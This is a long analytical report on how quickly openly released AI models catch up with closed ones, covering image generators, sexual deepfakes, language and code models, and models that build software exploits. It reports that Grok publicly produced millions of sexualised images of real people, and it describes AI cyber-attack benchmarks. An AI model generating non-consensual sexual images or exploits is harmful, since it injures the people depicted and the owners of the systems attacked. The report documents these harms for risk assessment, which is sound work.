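| Latent diffusion | 20 December 2021 | 245 days, or 8 months |
| DALL·E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 138 days, or 4.5 months |
| Imagen | 23 May 2022 | 91 days, or 3 months |

The 19.5 months between DALL·E and Stable Diffusion is an upper limit on how long it took for an openly released model to match DALL·E, because Stable Diffusion was well beyond DALL·E's level. By April 2022, the group behind latent diffusion had posted a smaller text-to-image model that scored better than DALL·E on the usual automatic measure of picture quality. That would make the lag to open release about 15 months.

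DALL·E 2 is the better starting point for realistic pictures, which are what matters for most deception. The resulting gap of four and a half months before Stable Diffusion could be slightly too short. OpenAI's later chronology lists GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model, in November 2021, which would make the gap nine months if GLIDE's pictures count as realistic enough. The gap could also be too short because Stable Diffusion produced smaller pictures than DALL·E 2 and followed complicated captions less faithfully, although those weaknesses hardly mattered for a plausible photograph of one person.

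Realistic fakes of named people reached the public with no lag. Stable Diffusion, an open model, offered them before DALL·E 2 did because it lacked DALL·E 2's block on public figures. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 open-source alternative Stable Diffusion is now available* reported that Stability AI's own website had a filter for sexual content and some limits on what users could type. People who downloaded the model could avoid both.

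Google's Imagen was the most cautious release. In May 2022 Google published a paper and sample pictures but released neither the model nor a public demo, citing the risk of misuse and the harmful content in its training data. Three months later the public could download a rival model, Stable Diffusion. When Stability AI announced it, the company credited insights from both DALL·E 2 and Imagen, so withholding Imagen's weights had not stopped its ideas from spreading.

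### The end of the waiting list

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in steps in 2022. The first users were 200 artists, researchers and other people the company trusted. By May, OpenAI was admitting 1,000 people a week from a waiting list (ARTnews, *DALL-E 2 Art Bot Open to All*, 2022). On 20 July it began inviting a million more, who got some free credits each month and could buy more at $15 for 115 requests (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It dropped the waiting list on 28 September, 175 days after first announcing the model and 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release.

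OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that months of real use had helped the company strengthen its filters against sexual and violent images and build new ways to detect misuse, "making wider availability possible today". *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022) puts the decision in the context of competition from a growing number of more accessible generators, including Midjourney, which had opened to the public in mid-July. *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) quotes a commenter who thought that DALL·E had "missed the boat".

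Both explanations are probably partly right. OpenAI had gone from 200 users to inviting a million people before Stable Diffusion was public, so it was already opening up. But once anybody could download a comparable model with no waiting list and a filter they could remove, keeping people off OpenAI's servers did very little to prevent misuse. Users also had an alternative, since Stable Diffusion had more than 10,000 testers making 1.7 million pictures a day even before its public release. At the end of September, DALL·E had 1.5 million users making just over two million pictures a day. By early November, when OpenAI let developers build DALL·E into their own products, it had more than three million users making four million pictures a day (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022).

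### Sexual images as a commodity

The most common serious abuse of both technologies is making sexual images of real people without their consent. Anyone could do this cheaply before realistic image generators existed. In June 2019 an anonymous developer began selling DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. It cost $50, and a free version put a watermark across the picture. After Vice reported on the app, the developer withdrew it within days, saying that misuse was too likely, but other people kept circulating copies.

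DeepNude's diffusion lag is hard to define because no research group had demonstrated what it did before the commodity tool appeared. The developer adapted general-purpose academic software from November 2016, and the delay is 31 months if measured from then. The paper behind that software gave little hint of the product, so it would have been hard to use the intervening time to prepare.

Prices fell quickly. *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), by the monitoring company Sensity, described a Telegram service that was free with a watermark and cost about $1.50 without one. Its users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women by the end of July 2020. Such sites and apps are now called "nudify" services. The analysis company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 of them in September 2023. In July 2025 the publication Indicator estimated that 85 such sites together averaged 18.5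 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year. Both counts show an established business with a large audience. They cover different sites, so they can't be used to measure a trend.

Open image models added a way to produce fakes of one chosen person repeatedly. *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), counted the model variants that do this. These variants are modified copies of an open model, or small files that modify one, so that it draws a particular individual. The study found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened and about three months after Stable Diffusion's release. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024, the last month of the study.

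The variants were free, but users could leave tips. All the deepfake variants together had earned roughly $1,500, or a hundredth of a cent per download, so supply didn't depend on profit. It also came from relatively few people. Just 2,804 accounts had uploaded all the variants, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. Hawkins and colleagues also saw production jump in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open model. By that December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai targeted an identifiable person. Each new open model seems to prompt another round of production at a higher quality.

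Of the 2,083 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux that the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women. Most of the hundred most popular variants on Civitai showed actresses and musicians, but more than a thousand others were tagged "Instagram", and one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Deepfake variants aren't necessarily sexual. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% and "nude" on only 0.2%, though uploaders had reason to avoid these tags because the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Download counts don't measure how many pictures people made, since someone can make any number of pictures after one download, and the data don't include private copies.

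Surveys give some idea of how far sexual deepfakes reach beyond celebrities. Hawkins and colleagues cite findings that 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and that 13% of British teenagers had some experience of sexually explicit deepfakes. The American figure is a loose measure of how common these deepfakes are, because hundreds of students may hear about the same one.

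### Grok

The largest known burst of such images came from a closed model, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on the social network X could post a public request to Grok and get a picture in reply. In December 2025 xAI added photo editing, and users began asking Grok to undress women in pictures that other people had posted. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

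*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The New York Times reporters had AI models classify 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. They compare this with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work to make than an image, but the difference in scale is still very large.

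The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation that studies online abuse, estimated a higher total of about three million sexualised images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classified 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised and scaled up to an estimated 4.6 million images over eleven days. It counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and classification errors would widen it. Neither this estimate of the total nor the lower one shows how many of the people pictured had agreed to it.

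This was free until 8 January, when X restricted image requests to paying customers. About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account on X to put real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards, and that the separate Grok app and website still made sexual images in private.

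*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) measured how often Grok was still making sexual images of real people. The study sampled two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made a picture. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexual images of real people that the user had explicitly asked for, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations examined. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the share is 2.94%.

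The fall from between 41% and 65% to 3% overstates the effect of the restrictions, because the January estimates counted every sexualised picture, not just those made in response to requests for sexualised pictures of real people. The fall was still large, and X could achieve it because Grok was a closed model. Civitai could remove variants from its own site, but it couldn't delete the copies from 14.9 million downloads.

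Nine of the 839 users who made the confirmed images were responsible for a fifth of the remaining abuse, so suspending a few accounts would have had a noticeable effect. About 81% of the targets looked female. Fontana and colleagues estimated that 23% were private individuals, but their AI model identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time, so that estimate is very unreliable.

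Grok made fake nudes easier to distribute, though they were already cheap to make. Fontana and colleagues point out that someone making one previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, users could ask for the picture in a public post and Grok would publish it in reply, often directly beneath the victim's own post.

### Images of children

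The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, has monitored AI-generated material since early 2023. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of AI videos that analysts found rose much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The analysts placed 65% of the 2025 AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

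The number of still images must therefore have fallen in 2025. A 14% increase implies a total of about 7,040 for 2024, almost all of them stills, against about 4,500 stills in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images as criminal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. That comparison is correct, but 2025 was a low year, and the half-year figure remains below the total for 2024. At the same pace, though, 2026 would end with more than 12,000 images, well above any earlier year. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

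These numbers cover only what the IWF found, which depends on where its analysts looked and what people reported. One large collection can noticeably change a year's total. The number of separate reports is less sensitive to large collections, and it rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). AI material remains a fairly small share of everything the IWF handles.

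Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed the pictures were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary photo editing. The 420 is therefore an upper limit on the AI cases reported to the service, and it doesn't include children who told no one.

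## Text and code models

Language models spread more slowly than image generators. OpenAI published GPT-3, which could write fluently on almost any subject, in May 2020, and nearly three years passed before anyone could download an equally capable model. In 2026, estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from three to ten months, depending on the tests and on the rule for counting two models as equal.

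### GPT-3 and its replicas

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in stages, but it kept GPT-3's 175 billion parameters private and sold access through an API. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of the think tank Rethink Priorities, tracks GPT-3 and eight similar models up to late 2022. It counts a model as a replica if its developers trained it from scratch using the same design and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

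In May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B barely met Cottier's threshold for performance comparable to GPT-3, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks. Researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights, so the release wasn't open. In mid-November 2022, Cottier was still 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was free for anyone to download. Tsinghua University's GLM-130B came close, but it also required approval.

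In March 2023, someone leaked LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had offered to approved researchers a week earlier. Meta had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, so the diffusion lag from GPT-3 to open release was about 33 months, ten months longer than the time to the first replica. The consumer-grade stage followed within days, because a compressed copy of the 13-billion-parameter version needed only about seven gigabytes of memory.

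Cottier concludes that computing power held GPT-3's imitators back most, followed by expertise. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and that the whole project cost $49 million, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. Meta spent about $6 million in total on its imitation, partly because it had newer chips. An organisation with $10 million for computing could have replicated the model with about four experienced people. With $2 million, it would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. Collecting the text cost well under $1 million. EleutherAI, an independent collective, tried and failed to replicate GPT-3.

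Google and DeepMind already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they didn't realize how useful such a model would be until OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, though it published nothing about it for another year. Cottier thinks that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have made the discovery about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. If he is right, the announcement of GPT-3 did more to spread the capability among the leading laboratories than any code or data.

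Using such a model was far cheaper than making one. BLOOM, a freely downloadable model of GPT-3's size, could produce 150 million words in a day for about $240 of rented computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. But setting it up would have taken a very good computer science graduate three months, and Cottier guessed that only hundreds to thousands of people had the money and skill to do it. BLOOM was also more than four times too large to fit on the best gaming graphics card. Cottier's cost figures are rough, with ranges often spanning a factor of ten, but his ranking of the obstacles is more reliable because computing cost so much more than anything else.

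### Codex and the open code models

OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model trained on public code, in July 2021. It tested Codex on HumanEval, a new set of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the model writes a function from a description, and a program checks whether the function works. Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt. In March 2022, Salesforce released the weights of CodeGen, which solved 29.3%. The first lag in coding, from Codex to a model with public weights that matched it on this test, was between eight and nine months.

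StarCoder, a better-known counterpart from a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, came out in May 2023. That was 22 months after Codex, but StarCoder scored 33.6%, well above the original Codex model. OpenAI's stronger Codex model, code-davinci-002, had reached 47% in March 2022, and no major open model matched that until Meta's Code Llama scored 48.8% in August 2023, 17 months later.

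A single test can give a misleading estimate of how quickly open models catch up. A day after Meta released Code Llama, the startup Phind announced a fine-tuned version that scored 69.5% on the coding test HumanEval, above the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 that March. This suggested that GPT-4's coding ability had reached open release in five months. Another team's version then scored 73.2%, but when that team retested GPT-4, it scored 82%. HumanEval had also been public for two years, and its short, self-contained problems are easy to train for.

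The coding gap seems to have shrunk since. Doubleword examined 18 measures published by the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that open models' lag on the company's coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The gaps on most of the other measures grew moderately, and the average gap stayed just under five months.

### From GPT-4 to the reasoning models

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI research that TIME reported in November 2024. Epoch AI found lags of five to 22 months on individual benchmarks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports a similar lag on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, where Llama took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level.

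Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that OpenAI built GPT-4's successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, mainly to be cheaper and faster. The capabilities that open developers were trying to match therefore barely improved until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research company SemiAnalysis, divide the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match an early leading closed model. They conclude that this time halved from each era to the next.

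| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Lag | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | LLaMA 13B, March 2023 (leak) | 33 months | Most tests in Meta's comparison |
| Codex, July 2021 | CodeGen, March 2022 | 8–9 months | 29% on HumanEval |
| code-davinci-002, March 2022 | Code Llama, August 2023 | 17 months | 47% on HumanEval |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | Epoch AI's benchmarks |
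| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | Some thresholds on separate tests |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months | Four-test average by Cloutier and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | Same method, newer tests |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | Same method, newer tests |

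The lags have clearly become shorter since GPT-4, but the halving is less certain. It is based on three eras, and it holds for the latest one only if the lag is measured from Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to catch it, which is well over half of 8.5 months. The two rows for o1-preview also differ by a factor of two. DeepSeek's first R1 matched o1-preview on several thresholds but was still 12 points behind on the average.

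### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

No model has taken every test, and old tests become useless once every new model scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

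*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

A model's expected score is 50% when its capability, *C*, equals the benchmark's difficulty, *D*. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore good at distinguishing between models near its own level but poor at distinguishing between much weaker or much stronger ones.

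Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. Results from models tested on both an easy test and a hard one show how much harder the second is, which links models that were never given the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this stitching. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so newer models do not automatically score higher.

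The index's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI rates a model only if it has at least four informative scores. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index uses the model's best result on each benchmark across settings, such as how long it may think. The index therefore measures what a model can do at full effort, which may be more than a casual user gets from it.

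### The same index gives four months, six or seven

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about seven points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and eight points, with a 90% interval of seven to 11 points. The increase from three to four months is poor evidence that the gap is widening, because the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second covers only five months.

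The four-month estimate also depends on a lenient rule that counts a statistical tie as catching up. The stricter rule gives six months. Under the lenient rule, a tie is easier to declare when a model's score is less certain, so patchy testing of open models can make the gap look shorter.

The points can also be converted into time. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that pace, eight points take about seven months, and the interval of seven to 11 points becomes six to nine months.

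The measured lag of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, depends on which closed model it is compared with. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 that November). This puts it 8.4 months behind if the lag is counted from GPT-5 and 5.0 months behind if it is counted from Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines, because counting from the closed model just below overestimates the lag and counting from the one just above underestimates it. A straight line between the two closed models gives a lag of 6.8 months. Six or seven months is therefore a better summary of Epoch AI's data than the four in its headline.

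These averages include the days between releases, when the gap grows by one day every day. Figures published on the day a new open model is released show the gap near its smallest. For example, if one open model is released four months behind the frontier and the next is released two months later, also four months behind, the gap grows from four months to six between releases and averages five. The figure published at each launch could still correctly be four months.

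### What fits on one gaming card

The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer, so the consumer-grade stage comes later. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate draws on two sets of exam questions, an index by Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

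The estimated lag varies with the benchmark. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with about 31 billion parameters. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above OpenAI's o1, which had come out just under eight months earlier. On LMArena, it ranked just above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was nine months old. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

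Epoch AI hasn't updated this estimate, but small models have kept improving. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, which takes up 15 gigabytes when compressed and fits on one graphics card. It scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has ten times as many parameters.

### Dating GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Several people tried to estimate how far it was behind the frontier, and the most thorough attempt came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

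CAISI also uses item response theory, but its simpler version gives each question a difficulty and no slope, so the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's capability and the question's difficulty. CAISI fitted this version to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the result.

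Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models are shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to match GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which is 3.4 months older. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi thought one could argue for a gap of four to seven months, but only by ignoring GLM-5.2's lack of vision, its weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks, and the strongest closed models.

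Z.ai made the boldest claim, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, from early February, on a private software test that CAISI had written. By that test, GLM-5.2 was more than four months behind.

### Public and private tests

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without improving its other abilities as much. The questions may end up in the training data, or developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Keeping the questions secret prevents the first problem but only limits the second, because developers can still train the model on the same type of question.

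The study of 17 benchmarks that found the gap growing since January 2025 also found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. It used about 110 comparisons in all, and the trend was much the same in both groups. Heavier benchmark tuning by open developers would explain the difference in lag, and Epoch AI also sees some evidence of such tuning.

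Tuning may not explain the whole difference. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the models' scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and closed models may have gained an advantage on ARC-AGI too, because testing them meant sending questions to their developers. All three of the study's reasoning tests were private, so part of the difference may come from the subject being tested.

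CAISI's results give a partial check, because it hosted the open model itself. SWE-bench Verified is a public test of fixing faults in real software, and PortBench is CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public test and five times on the private one, as the tuning explanation predicts. But Claude Opus 4.8's odds were 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both. If GLM-5.2's public score were mainly due to tuning, it should also have fallen further behind Opus on the private test.

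The private results are probably the better guide to misuse, since criminals rarely need a model to answer benchmark questions. The true gap is likely longer than the public tests suggest, though not necessarily twice as long.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Every figure so far is measured from a closed model's release or announcement. Epoch AI notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, and that its index leaves out models with too few public test results. Both omissions can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

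Cloutier and colleagues give some idea of how long laboratories hold finished models before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Llama 3.1 405B therefore arrived 16 months after GPT-4's release but more than 23 months after the end of its training. If Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, 114 days passed before the company released the related model Fable 5. Developers of open models also hold finished models for a while, so adding the whole delay to the gap between laboratories would overstate that gap.

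### The newest evidence

The four-month estimate from May is still the latest figure for general ability on Epoch AI's list of its research on open models. Later results are mixed. In August, Cloutier and colleagues reported that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their set of agent benchmarks, although Moonshot published K3's weights less than two months after Anthropic released Fable 5. The group still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for real tasks.

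In September Epoch AI published a test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. Developers probably had little reason to train models for this task, so the test is a useful check on the more popular benchmarks.

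## Models that find and exploit software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner did not intend, such as reveal a password or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of the flaw. Most attacks need both, and AI models became good at finding flaws before they became good at building exploits.

The spread of hacking ability is easier to measure than the spread of voice cloning, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, whereas cloned voices have to be judged by a panel of listeners. Two governments have also run the same tests on open-weight and closed models since 2025. In these tests, open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones, depending mainly on whether the task was to solve a short puzzle, build a working exploit or carry out a long attack on a whole network.

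### Mythos Preview sets the level

The most important starting date is 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, explains that the company was alarmed because the model could turn a flaw into a complete attack without help.

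ExploitBench tests models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that still has it, along with the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Software then checks which of 16 abilities, ranked by severity, the exploit gives an attacker. The most severe is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any commands inside the program. Mythos Preview achieved this on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard achieved it at all, on two flaws, with the help of proprietary software built around it.

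The second test, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. Given two hours for each, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, exploited 15. Anthropic ran these trials itself, although the academics who created ExploitBench checked its results and transcripts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into a specialised version of Epoch's capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equal, partly because several testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

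The index mostly measures how well models build exploits. The evidence that they have suddenly become much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The diffusion lag for finding flaws may therefore be very short, but Epoch AI knows of no public test that is still hard enough to measure it.

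### The British study of July 2026

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two methods to test the open-weight models GLM-5.2, from June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as breaking weak encryption or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts with at least ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro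 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. The model has to plan and carry out an entire attack alone. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

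GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on the long attack, compared with five months on narrow tasks.

AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The gap may well have narrowed, but the newer figure is based on two models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, independently found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. That is also a gap of four months, two months shorter than the gap CAISI found for the model's overall ability.

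The open models were also cheaper to run, at the developers' advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Full run on the cyber range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

V4-Pro got less far into the network, so the low price of a run is for a weaker result. The last two rows are the fairer comparison because both models succeeded every time.

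AISI acknowledges that the range has no one defending the network, no software to detect intruders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It warned that matching the closed models of February did not mean open models would soon repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Kimi K3 gets further, but not to the top

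Kimi K3 gave the first sign of whether they would. The British and American institutes tested it together and reported on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

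Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But partial exploits count toward the score, and Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and their overall estimate for Kimi K3 came from ExploitBench alone because of how the model was hosted. They also switched off the filters around the closed models to test those models' full ability. The comparison therefore measures how far open models trail the best hacking ability that American companies have released in any form, and the versions on general sale, which keep their filters, are less useful to a criminal.

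The security company Irregular has a similar test, CyScenarioBench, in which a model must sustain a long attack across several systems. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026, starting with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so the lag between closed and open release at this threshold was between seven and eight months.

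### GLM-5.3 and the level of Mythos Preview

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. That puts the open release at about 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after Mythos Preview. If the two models are equally capable, this was the lag from first demonstration to open release.

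*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's own researchers, provides the most direct comparison. In its exploit-building tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a lead of six percentage points for Mythos Preview to a lead of three for GLM-5.3. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. GLM-5.3 had caught up by Epoch AI's lenient rule, which requires only a statistical tie, but not by the stricter rule.

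Z.ai's own figures give a similar but less uniform picture. The reporters Baptista and Chen list a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, compared with the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview using different software around the model. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks within two hours each, about two thirds of Mythos Preview's total. This comparison is rough because, according to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai used 869 of the tasks and adjusted the time limit for the speed of each model. Still, 105 is far more than the 15 tasks Opus 4.6 completed in February. On this test, GLM-5.3 performed at a level that closed models reached sometime between early February and early April, so it lagged them by between 4.7 and about seven months.

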